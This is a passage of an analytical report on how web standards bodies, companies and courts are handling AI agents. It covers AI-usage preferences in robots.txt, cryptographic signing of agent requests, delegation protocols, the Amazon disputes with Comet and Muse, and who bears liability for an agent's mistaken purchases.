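| **What it asks for** | Not to track, which the W3C group never managed to define | Not to sell or share personal information, as California law defines those terms |
| **Who must obey** | Nobody | Businesses that California's privacy law covers |
| **Cost of ignoring it** | Bad publicity | State enforcement |

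California's privacy rules require covered businesses to treat the Global Privacy Control signal as a valid request to opt out of the sale or sharing of personal data, and the state has taken action against companies that ignored it. From January 2027, California will require browsers to offer a setting that sends such a signal.

Comparing Do Not Track with Global Privacy Control comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of legal force, but the signals also differed in other ways. Global Privacy Control restricts companies less, since they can comply and still collect data for their own use. It also arrived when some browsers already blocked much third-party tracking, so advertisers had less tracking left to defend. It has legal force only where the law recognises it, and a legal duty does not show how many firms comply.

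California's law may have helped most by defining what counted as selling data. The W3C group had needed advertisers and privacy advocates to agree on what "track" meant, and each side could block the other. Once the legislature had settled its definition, engineers only had to write a signal that referred to it. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, the legislature supplied the public classification that the parties could not produce themselves.

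Requiring disclosure alone did not get many websites to honor Do Not Track. Since 2014, California has required websites that collect personal information to disclose how they respond to the signal. A site could comply by stating that it ignored the signal, and many did.

### AI preferences and the meaning of "AI"

The IETF's AI Preferences group, AIPREF, has had the same difficulty with definitions as the Do Not Track group. In a paper for a 2024 workshop that preceded AIPREF, OpenAI argued that robots.txt had already become the usual way to opt out of AI crawling. It conceded that this method was incomplete because many creators do not control the sites where their work appears.

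The IETF chartered the AI Preferences working group in January 2025 to standardise a vocabulary of preferences and ways to attach them to content. The charter in *AI Preferences (aipref)* excludes technical enforcement, authentication of crawlers and auditing of AI training, leaving others to decide whether to honour the preferences.

The request may still gain legal force. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, explains that the AIPREF work arose partly from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but its signatories, including most of the largest American and European model companies, commit to respecting machine-readable preferences. In one AIPREF meeting, a participant argued that the European Commission would probably treat an IETF standard as binding through the code. Paul Keller, an editor of the vocabulary, replied that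 current EU law does not make any of the work mandatory. Every side therefore has a reason to fight over wording, since a loose definition might later bind them.

Early drafts put one broad category above all the others. Suresh Krishnan, one of the chairs, said this would let a site owner refuse everything and then allow only the uses they understood (IETF, *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting*, 2025). Another participant wanted a category as broad as "text and data mining", the automated analysis of works that EU copyright law lets rights holders refuse. Opponents feared that a broad category would also block uses nobody meant to stop, such as screen readers, captioning and academic research. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has objected to the project more broadly. Its article *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (Noble, 2026) defends automated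 access to public information as central to an open internet. Advocates for users often disagreed with both publishers and AI companies, so the dispute had at least three sides.

The group believed it was nearly finished when it issued a last call in September 2025, but several participants then raised fundamental objections. The most important, according to IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), was that AI is a technique and not a purpose, so a preference against AI is a bit like a preference against the Python programming language. This objection, which undid the voluntary standard, is much the same argument the Harvard Library Innovation Lab used to doubt that a regulator could govern agents.

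The group turned to defining purposes. By March 2026, according to IETF minutes (2026), it had removed many of the contentious terms and was aiming for a "minimum viable product".

### Three disputed words

"Training" was the easiest of the main terms to define, but it still posed problems. A broad definition would cover spam filters and systems that detect child abuse images. A narrow one, limited to models designed to generate content, would not cover a model trained for another purpose and later used as a chatbot. A poll recorded in IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) favoured the broad version. The August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), instead bases the definition on how a company uses the model. It defines training as changing the learned parameters of a model that generates synthetic content. This seems to exclude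 spam filters but include a model that later becomes a chatbot.

"Search" was harder because publishers want to refuse AI training without disappearing from search results, but search companies told the group that they train and use models throughout their search systems. Refusing training could therefore remove a site from search, and publishers who depend on search traffic could hardly risk that. The August draft treats search as a separate use. This category covers applications whose main purpose is to select pages and direct users to them, with a link to each page, but not summaries. A search company may train models on the pages if it uses those models only for search.

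The third dispute concerns pages that an AI system retrieves when a user asks a question. The group has called this "inference", "AI use", "AI output" and "AI input". Publishers told the April meeting that this crawling was replacing search traffic, and that AI answers misattributed their work. One critic replied that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the bargain of the open web. In 2025 the two positions on a broad category "proved to be irreconcilable", according to Open Future (2026), Keller's organisation. The editors kept the category then, but the August 2026 draft contains only the training and search categories.

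The dispute over retrieval matters most for personal agents, because they work by fetching pages for a user. Participants have not settled whether a preference should apply when the user pastes in the address herself. IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of the November 2025 meetings, reports that nobody could say where the duty to respect a preference ends when one agent passes a page to another.

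Even the parts of the August draft that look agreed are provisional, because its note to readers states that the contents do not reflect the group's consensus, "either in whole or part". The draft defines three values for each use: allowed, disallowed and unknown. If two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies. The draft takes no position on what companies should do when a preference is unknown, and it leaves them free to ignore any preference.

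### Four companies move first

On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a separate draft, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the same day that they would support it. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, describes how it works. A site owner writes an ordinary robots.txt group, but the name on the first line stands for a purpose instead of a crawler:

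```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This opts everything except the press kit out of training by any company that honours the signal. Site owners no longer have to find and list each new crawler. The draft reuses existing commands, so many current crawlers could read the signal with little change.

The default favours the AI companies. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that the general group marked with an asterisk never counts as a training preference. A site owner who already asks every crawler to stay away therefore expresses no preference about training until they add the new lines. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher opts out. In the Do Not Track dispute, advertisers rejected a default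 that favoured users. The default probably matters at least as much here, because most small sites will never edit the file.

The companies can also still get the same material in other ways. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents publishers, notes that they have not promised to stop buying data from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. He calls the signal "window dressing", though he still thinks it worth having. Meta has not committed to it. The signal's meaning will also differ slightly between companies, since Google will treat it as a refusal of grounding in Gemini as well.

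Cooper mainly criticizes the draft for having no equivalent for search. Google and Microsoft control almost the entire search market, and they could have let sites allow search and refuse training in one simple statement. The definition they needed was mostly settled. Instead the four companies agreed on training, while the industry's attention has shifted to answers that draw on pages retrieved for each question. This roughly fits the theory's prediction. The companies could all easily use one format for a training refusal, whereas a shared rule on retrieval would limit a product that each is trying to expand.

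Kelley's draft has no formal standing at the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 such individual drafts a year. Springer calls the companies' early support "the antithesis" of the standards process. But wide use may matter more than approval, as with TCP/IP. If site owners add the lines because four of the largest AI companies read them, the signal could become the standard in practice whatever the group decides.

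The group missed its August 2026 deadline, which it had already moved back a year, and published another version of the vocabulary in September. According to a Japanese guide, AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), the current text again has a third category, for content that an AI system uses as input to its answers. Cooper reported in early November that this category was still contentious.

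The group scheduled sessions at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. On 6 November, the group's other chair, Mark Nottingham, was polling members about another meeting in February 2027, according to the IETF mailing list. Microsoft plans to start honouring the companies' signal on 1 February. Google expects to follow early in the year, Anthropic has begun work on it, and OpenAI promises support within months. Large AI companies may therefore follow a rule on training before the IETF agrees on one. The rule on retrieval, which would affect personal agents most, remains in dispute.

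## Identification: whether agents will say who they are

A website can't apply a rule to one company's agent unless it can recognise that agent. Robots.txt relies on the user-agent string, a line of text in which a program names itself, and any program can copy another's. Sites also check the network address a request comes from, but providers often rent addresses from cloud companies, which share them among customers and reassign them.

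A site also needs to know more than the company's name. When an agent asks to return a customer's boots, the shop may want to know which company's agent it is, whom it acts for and what that person authorised it to do. Knowing one of these doesn't establish the others. When the user's agent returned her coat instead, the shop could have known both the company and the customer without knowing that she hadn't authorised that return.

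Engineers have made most progress on identifying the company, which is the easiest of these problems because it requires nothing from the user.

### Signing a request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol that lets a provider prove that a request came from its agent. The provider creates a pair of linked keys. It signs messages with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the IETF's working draft, set out the steps. First the provider publishes its public key in a directory at a fixed address on its own domain. Its agent then adds three headers, which are lines of information that accompany a web request. For an imaginary provider they might look like this:

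```
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796428800; expires=1796428860;
    keyid="p7Qd..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mX4v...:
```

The shop uses the first header to find the public key. The second lists what the signature covers, here the shop's domain name ("@authority") and the provider's address. It also gives the signature's start and expiry times, in seconds since 1970, and a fingerprint of the key. The third is the signature. The general method for signing parts of a web request comes from RFC 9421, which the IETF published in February 2024. Web Bot Auth mainly adds rules about what to sign and where to find the key.

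When the request arrives, the shop fetches the provider's directory, picks the key with the matching fingerprint and checks the signature. Often a security company that handles the shop's traffic does this for it. Either can keep a copy of the key for later requests. If the signature is valid, the shop can log, limit, admit or block requests according to the provider's web address. A provider can replace its keys without losing its reputation, because the shop identifies it by its address rather than by its keys.

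A valid signature proves only that someone who holds the key signed the parts of the message it covers. Meunier and Major point out that it does not show whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. If it covers only the shop's domain name, it works for any page on the site until it expires, so someone who intercepts it can reuse it. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. Cloudflare, the web infrastructure company that proposed the protocol, suggests about a minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026). Unless the agent adds a further code, the signature also does not cover the contents of any form the agent submits. In the dispute over the coat, a basic signature could help to show that Muse had contacted the shop, but not which item it had asked to return.

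The protocol also does not stop a provider from abandoning one web address and setting up another, and a domain name costs only a few dollars. Meunier and Major do not try to solve this problem. They designed the protocol for honest providers that want sites to recognise them again. A shop that worries about dishonest providers has to make new identities costly itself.

### Companies that signed before there was a standard

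Cloudflare published its proposal on 15 May 2025 and began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme on 1 July. In August it added a category for signed agents. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that it did so because individual users now direct bots that once took instructions only from their owners. The IETF approved a working group on the subject on 23 October, when the protocol had been in use for almost four months.

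The group's charter, in IETF's *Web Bot Auth*, covers agents that act for users but excludes authenticating the users themselves, assigning reputations to bots, and finding ways to tell unsigned bots from people. The group planned to send its technical specifications for final review by April 2026 and its operational advice by August. It missed the April date, adopting its first draft of the signing protocol only on 1 September, according to IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). In early September the group's page still listed no document for the operational advice.

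Many large companies have gone ahead anyway. OpenAI signs the requests of its ChatGPT agent, and Amazon's cloud division signs traffic from the browsers it provides for other companies' agents. Google signs some of its agent's requests, but calls the system experimental and advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default. Shopify supports the protocol, and Visa and Mastercard have built their schemes for agent payments on the same foundation.

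Meta has also begun signing some requests from its Muse agent, which previously did not identify itself to the sites it visited. Jérôme Segura of DataDome, which sells bot detection, noticed that the signatures began around 12 October 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test*. Meta had not announced the change, and at the end of October Muse was still signing relatively few requests.

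Meta's choice matters more than most because a few companies send most of the traffic. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN Security, another bot-detection company, saw in October. Muse alone sent 59%. If both companies signed all their requests, nearly nine in ten of the requests HUMAN saw would carry proof of origin, without hundreds of firms having to agree. But HUMAN can count only the agents it recognises, so well-disguised ones would be missing from the total.

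Signatures also do nothing at a site that doesn't check them. DataDome sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 popular websites, and 65.3% let all ten through, according to Rijo's *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (2026). DataDome has a commercial interest in showing that sites are unprotected, but if the figure is roughly right, an unsigned agent can already go almost anywhere on most of these sites, and a signature would gain it little.

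### The objections in Montréal and an anonymous alternative

The working group met in Montréal less than two weeks after the IETF approved the charter, and many of those present disagreed with the charter. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), the chairs dropped the planned presentations to go back over what problem the group was trying to solve.

Eric Rescorla, a security engineer, argued that the internet is for users and that anonymous browsing is worth protecting. He wanted to help sites cope with bots that send too much traffic, without helping them discriminate between particular bots. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, that checks which prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can show it different prices. Alissa Cooper asked whether sites really cared about identity or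 were using it as a poor substitute for information about behaviour. Mark Nottingham, who also co-chairs the AI preferences group, saw some advantages in identity but warned that reputations build up over time, which would favour established bots. Gillmor suspected that disguised bots and sites would keep trying to outwit each other anyway, so the protocol might only create a fast lane for well-resourced providers.

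Under rough consensus, the group has to answer such objections. The September draft lets each client decide whether to sign its requests and each site decide how to treat unsigned ones. This is a reasonable limit on a technical document, but it doesn't address Gillmor's worry about what happens if most sites make the same choice.

Rescorla and Barnes have since proposed another design in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026). It lets an agent prove that it belongs to a vetted group without revealing which member it is. The operator first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks whether applicants meet its published conditions, such as being a registered company or paying a fee. The anchor then issues a signed endorsement. On its first visit to a site, the agent uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that it holds a valid endorsement without showing the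 endorsement itself. The proof includes a code that is always the same for a given endorsement, site and period, so the agent can't claim a second allowance in that period. The site, or a service that works with it, then issues a credential that is good for a limited number of requests.

The site learns which anchor vetted the agent but can't link one visit to the next. This works for a rule against overloading a site, because the limit is built into the credential and nobody has to find and punish offenders, but not for rules that depend on remembering who broke them. Rescorla and Barnes accept that a site could not keep a list of banned agents or audit a particular agent's behavior. If an anonymous agent cheated a shop, the shop could complain to the anchor but could not say which agent was responsible. If registration is cheap, an operator might also collect several credentials, which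 raises the problem of new identities again.

The group gave the two drafts 40 minutes each at its July 2026 meeting, according to the agenda (IETF, 2026), and adopted the signing draft in September. Rescorla and Barnes describe their draft as an early version that has not had significant security analysis. Another design may also reach a standards body. Cloudflare is working with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on a protocol to handle bot traffic without CAPTCHAs, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic* (2026).

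### Showing whom an agent acts for

A delegation credential is a record, which a shop can check, that a particular person has allowed a particular agent to do certain things. It would show the shop that its customer sent the agent.

A user can let an agent sign in to a shop with her password. The shop sees the right account, but the agent can do anything she can do, including changing the delivery address or closing the account. A better method is for the user to sign in on the shop's own page and choose what the agent may do. The shop then gives the agent a token, a code that works only for those actions and that the shop can cancel. Many websites already use this method, known as OAuth, when someone connects one app to another. A payment company can also sign a record that the user approved a purchase up to some limit. That record may be enough for buying boots, but not for returning them,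 which is a matter between the customer and the shop.

Cloudflare has tried to start work on a common approach. *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (Cloudflare, 2026), published on 5 November, argues that sites now see an intermediary where they used to see a user. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, explains Cloudflare's principle that users and sites should keep the same relationship and responsibilities as if the user had visited in person. Sites used to be able to block intermediaries such as VPNs and ask people to switch them off, but Cloudflare thinks this won't work once most traffic comes from agents. Its customers can already use a "hashed user ID", a scrambled code that stands for one account, to act against a single abusive user without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. Cloudflare also announced a Trusted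 Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, but did not name its members.

None of these approaches is clearly ahead, partly because each relies on a different firm to vouch for the user. The shop does this with tokens, and the payment company does it with signed purchase records. The firm that vouches also learns what the user does and can refuse to vouch, so each firm has reason to prefer the approach it controls. This is the coordination game with conflicting interests, and the IETF group that might have been a neutral place to resolve it has excluded the subject from its charter.

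Delegation is also harder for a shop to support than signatures. A shop can check a signature from a provider it has never heard of, or have its security company do the checking. To accept delegation tokens, it has to change its own account system and decide which actions to offer, and that is a lot of work for a shop that rarely sees an agent.

### Amazon against Comet and Muse

While engineers worked on these designs, a dispute over unlabelled agents went to court. Perplexity, an AI search company, offers a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon wanted the agent to identify itself in Amazon's store, and Perplexity declined. It argued that an agent acting on a customer's instructions has the same permission to be there as the customer.

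Amazon sued in November 2025 and won an injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, vacated it on 4 August, holding that the user is the one who accesses Amazon's site. Laws against hacking punish people who enter a computer system without authorisation, so it is much harder to call the agent an intruder if the person accessing the site is a customer with an Amazon account.

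The ruling did not settle whether an agent has to say what it is. Amazon's customers accept its Conditions of Use, and a contract can prohibit things that hacking law allows. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon claims that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company told the judges.

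Amazon had started blocking Muse the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent was breaching the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta had refused. Amazon complained that Meta never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords, which go into secure storage. Meta did not respond to journalists' questions about the block.

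Amazon compared Muse to food delivery apps, which it expects to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is fair for an app that advertises a restaurant's menu and takes orders for it, but weaker when a customer already has an Amazon account and wants help using it. Amazon also objected that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. A clearly labelled agent would bypass them too, so honest identification would probably not have been enough to get Muse in.

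The court's reasoning may not extend to Muse. Muse runs its browser on Meta's machines, so a judge could more easily conclude that Meta is doing the accessing. But Amazon could block Muse on its own site under its own terms without waiting for a court to decide this, and no regulator for agents was involved on either side.

### The Personal Agent Protocol

On 6 October, about two weeks after the block, Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents for businesses, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". It combines the company's identity, the user's identity and the user's permission in one session. According to its website, the protocol is needed because companies currently either block an agent or let it act with all of the user's powers, and both sides waste effort on detection and evasion.

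The specification appeared quickly, with draft 0.1 coming out on 9 October, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) from the independent tracker poppy.md. An agent first looks at a fixed address on the company's site for a file called poppy.json, which lists the ways to connect. It can then ask about stock or the returns policy as a guest. If the task needs an account, the user signs in, usually on the company's own page, and chooses read-only or write access. The company can treat everything that follows as part of the same visit.

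In *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026), the agent signs its messages, so the company knows which agent it is dealing with. The user's ID is different at each company, so two companies can't link their records about her by matching IDs. Her password never reaches the AI model. Before an action with real consequences, the company writes out exactly what will happen and the user approves it. If the company changes the details, it needs a new approval.

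That last step could have prevented the mistaken return, because the shop would have proposed returning one coat and the user, who meant the boots, would have had a chance to notice. Choosing between read-only and write access would not have helped, because permission to return boots is also permission to return a coat. The tracker lists finer limits among the features planned for later.

Version 1.0 was out by mid-November. The Korean forum post *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies are working with the designers, that Shopify's stores publish the file automatically and that Muse looks for it first at every site it visits. Shops on Shopify therefore benefit from Poppy without doing anything, an advantage inter-domain multicast never had. But the post also reports that on 17 November the files of three Shopify stores and the finance company Mercury all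 used version 0.4, which is incompatible with 1.0, so an agent built only for 1.0 could not have used them. The sample is small and the stores may have updated since, but sites that support the protocol evidently do not always support the same version.

Signed approvals are also still a planned feature. Until they are available, a company that wants to prove the user agreed to a return may have little evidence beyond the agent's report.

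### When it pays to identify

A protocol can make identification easy without making it worthwhile. Suppose a purchase is worth 10 to an agent's user and provider together. If a shop catches the agent hiding its identity, the user and provider lose the purchase and another 5, perhaps because the shop suspends the user's account. If shops catch 20% of the agents that hide, hiding is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 on average.

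An agent that identifies itself runs no such risk, but it makes the purchase only if the shop admits it. If shops admit a share *a* of honest agents, identification is worth 10*a*. It is therefore the better choice only if *a* is at least 0.7. In general, if a purchase is worth *V*, detection costs *C* and shops catch a share *q* of disguised agents, identification pays when

*a* ≥ 1 − *q*(1 + *C*/*V*).

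The 20% detection rate in the example may be too high. Resemble AI, which sells a detector, tested six rival tools, and they caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents, according to *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). The table varies the detection rate and keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Share of disguised agents caught | Average value of hiding | Share of honest agents that shops must admit |
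|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 9.5 | 95% |
| 14.8% | 7.8 | 78% |
| 20% | 7.0 | 70% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 25% |
| 67% | 0 | Any |

Shops may admit more agents than the headlines about Amazon suggest. HUMAN's customers blocked nearly 9% of agent traffic in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *ai agent traffic dips in may but blocking rates keep climbing*, so about 91% got through. In the example, that would be enough to make identification worthwhile if shops caught 14.8% of disguised agents, but not if they caught 3.1%. The figure is only a rough guide because it mixes agents that identified themselves with agents that HUMAN detected, and it covers requests, not purchases. In October, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages, and a shop that lets an agent browse may still block it at the checkout.

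Better detection would change the result most directly. Resemble AI reports that its product caught at least 98.8% of the same agents, which would make hiding a losing strategy. But it published neither the sample size nor the rate at which the product mistakes people for agents. If 50 of a shop's 1,000 visitors were agents, and the detector caught 98.8% of them but also flagged 2% of the people, it would stop about 49 agents and 19 people. More than a quarter of those turned away would be human customers, which few shops would accept at the checkout.

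A larger penalty also works. If the penalty for being detected is 20 instead of 5, hiding is worth only 4, and shops need to admit just 40% of honest agents. A large provider may face such a penalty even when each visit is hard to detect. At a detection rate of 3.1%, a shop has a 96% chance of catching at least one of 100 disguised agents from the same provider. If the shop then acts against all the provider's agents, the provider loses much more than it would from one suspended account. Amazon's block of Muse was a penalty of this kind.

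Shops could also make identification more rewarding. If labelled agents could use a faster, more reliable route that raised the value of an admitted purchase from 10 to 14, admission at half of all shops would be enough. Poppy seems designed to work this way, since an agent gets the company's direct connections only by identifying itself.

All of these calculations treat admission as a matter of chance, which may be too simple. Once shops publish their policies in a file, an agent knows before it arrives whether a shop will let it in, so it can identify itself where it is welcome and disguise itself elsewhere. At a shop that refuses all agents, an agent still gets 7 by hiding and nothing by identifying itself. Public policies would therefore make labels common at shops that admit agents, but the other shops would get as much disguised traffic as before unless detection, contracts or the courts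 deterred it.

Events so far match the incentives only loosely. OpenAI signed its agent's requests, as the theory predicted for a large provider. But Perplexity refused to label Comet, and Meta launched Muse without a label even though Meta and Amazon are business partners with much more at stake than one sale. Meta began signing about three weeks after Amazon's block, as one would expect if the block had made hiding less attractive. Meta has given no reason, though, and large companies don't usually build such systems in three weeks.

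### The case against compulsory labels

If agents won't always identify themselves voluntarily, sites or governments could require it. Several participants in the IETF discussions think this would do more harm than good.

Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, sorts the uses of authentication by how much people dispute them. He finds little objection to limiting bots that overload a site or to checking whether a bot obeys robots.txt. The dispute is over letting sites decide which bots to admit. Requiring every bot to authenticate may make it hard to launch a new one, and in some markets could push traffic towards a few large firms. Sites would also gain power over how people read them, since they could block accessibility tools as easily as shopping agents. Some people also value bots, such as the one that compares prices for Consumer Reports, as a check on powerful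 sites.

Nottingham notes that some bots also have disproportionate power over sites, which weakens the last point. A small shop, for example, has less power than Muse. Labels can also help small bots. Today a bot's reputation is tied mostly to its network address, so a developer who rents a server may inherit a previous customer's bad record and has to start again after moving. With a signature, the developer can carry a good record from one server to the next. Whether labels favour large or small providers probably depends on how sites treat names they don't know.

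The effect on privacy also depends on who runs the agent. A Muse signature shows only that the visitor is one of Muse's millions of users. But someone who builds an agent at home and signs its requests from her own domain may be giving her name to every site it visits. A uniform labelling duty would therefore reduce privacy most for people who run their own agents. An anonymous credential like the one Rescorla and Barnes propose would protect her better, but it would make her agent's misconduct harder to trace.

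These objections are strongest for agents that read public pages, which a person could browse without giving a name. They are much weaker once an agent signs in to a shop, because the shop already knows who the customer is and learns from a label only that software is acting for them. The label helps the shop tell a customer's agent from a thief, which the customer also wants. Shops could make this distinction themselves by asking for a signature only at sign-in or checkout.

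Competition is a harder problem because it arises where the privacy objection is weakest. Amazon runs its own shopping assistant, so it has a reason unrelated to security to turn away other companies' agents. If every agent had to identify itself at sign-in, Amazon could use that information to block its rivals' agents, and its customers could not get around the block without breaking the rule.

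## Liability: who pays when an agent errs

Courts generally hold a company responsible for the software it deploys. Within that default, banks, card networks and agent providers have themselves written most of the detailed rules on who pays for an agent's mistakes.

### The legal default

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. It said passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused the refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because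 a chatbot is just part of the company's website, and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

The decision binds no other court, and better drafting might have changed the result. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but lost that point because it never produced them.

Moffatt dealt with the company's own software. When a personal agent shops for someone, either the provider or the user could be considered the one deploying it. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), which Stripe's terms rely on, suggests it is the user. Minnesota's version of the rule, *Automated Transactions*, allows contracts between electronic agents even if nobody reviewed what they did. Section 10 of the uniform act lets a person cancel some mistaken orders, but it was written for someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's software. A shopper who mistypes a quantity into a shop's ordering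 bot may qualify, but it is much less clear that she does when her own agent gets the quantity wrong.

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was more at fault. In a dispute over an agent's mistaken order, the provider, the shop and the user could therefore still blame one another.

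### How card networks divide losses

Card networks set the most detailed private liability rules that agents now face. A typical card payment involves the cardholder's bank (the issuer), the shop's bank (the acquirer) and a network such as Visa or Mastercard between them. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the issuer usually refunds her first. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the issuer may then pass the loss through the network to the acquirer, and so to the shop, unless the shop can show that the cardholder properly authorised the payment. A shop that loses this reversal, called a chargeback, forfeits the sale and pays a fee.

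Under US federal law, cardholders owe little or nothing for unauthorised use of a credit card, and they can dispute charges for goods that never arrived or were not as agreed. The card networks' rules go further and bind a very large number of banks and shops that have no contract with one another. To take cards, a shop must accept these rules in its contract with its acquirer.

In October 2015 the card networks used their liability rules to bring chip cards to the United States without a law requiring them. Criminals could easily copy the magnetic stripe on older cards, and issuers generally bore the losses when someone used a copy in a shop. The new rule moved the loss to whichever side had not adopted the chip.

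| | Shop can read chips | Shop can't read chips |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank issued a chip card** | Issuer pays | Shop's side pays |
| **Bank issued a stripe-only card** | Issuer pays | Issuer pays |

If neither side had upgraded, the issuer paid as before. But once banks had sent out chip cards, any shop without a chip reader took on losses it had never borne. Visa reported that the number of US merchant locations accepting chip cards rose from about 392,000 in September 2015 to more than 3 million by the end of 2018. It also reported that counterfeit fraud fell by about three-quarters at shops that had upgraded. Petrol stations, whose pumps are expensive to replace, were slower, and the networks postponed the liability shift for pumps from 2017 to 2021.

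Total card fraud rose after the rule took effect, at least at first. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person fraud fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, notes that the American industry moved years after the rest of the world. Some merchants sued, alleging that the networks had unlawfully agreed to impose the shift together.

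Chip cards show that a private body can get millions of firms to change their equipment by changing who pays for fraud. They are a weaker precedent for agents' mistakes, because anyone can check whether a shop has a chip reader, while whether an agent made a mistake is often a matter of interpretation.

### Diamond traders

Private liability rules can also work without a dominant company. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described the New York Diamond Dealers Club, whose members traded valuable stones on a handshake. Members agreed to take disputes to the club's arbitrators, who were also dealers. If a dealer refused to pay an award, the club could post his picture in the trading hall and notify other diamond exchanges around the world. Few dealers could risk that, since nobody would then trade with them on credit. The law-merchant model relies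 on much the same threat, but the diamond dealers used it in practice.

If the dealer still didn't pay, a judge could enforce the arbitration award. The system also depended on a fairly small membership, with many members connected by family and religion, and on reputations that took years to build. Customers who bought a ring from a jeweller were not members and got nothing from the system.

Visa's scheme for agents has a similar sanction. Agent providers have to register with the network, and Visa can disqualify them. But users and small shops have no say in whether Visa disqualifies a provider, while the diamond dealers judged one another.

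### A $200 pair of boots

Suppose the user who sent back her boots asks her agent to buy a replacement pair, waterproof and in her size, for no more than $200. The agent buys a $200 pair that isn't waterproof, and she disputes the charge.

Several schemes now try to record what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed "mandates". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an open mandate states the user's limits before the agent starts shopping, and a closed mandate ties the user's approval to the final checkout and payment. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes, in which a registered agent pays with a token, the network's limited card credential. None of these records determines who pays. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from a company that sells software for fighting chargebacks, finds no protocol that divides the loss between shops,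 issuers and agent platforms.

The table follows the $200 through existing card rules and some variations on the story.

| What happened | Who probably pays the $200 |
|---|---|
| A thief's agent paid with her card through a network's agent scheme | Her bank |
| A thief's agent typed in her card number at the checkout | The shop, unless she passed an identity check |
| The shop sent boots that differed from its listing | The shop |
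| Her own agent ignored "waterproof", and she paid by Visa credit card | The user or the shop |
| Her own agent ignored "waterproof", and she paid by American Express through a registered agent | American Express, or perhaps the shop |
| Her own agent ignored "waterproof", and she paid with a stablecoin | The user |

Fraud is the easier case. The network schemes put most of the risk on the issuer because the shop has accepted a verified agent and a valid token. Outside those schemes, a shop can shift the loss to the issuer by having the cardholder complete an online identity check, such as entering a code sent to her phone. An agent often can't complete this check. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* explains that the check looks for signs of a person, such as typing rhythm, and requires a code when it detects a data centre instead.

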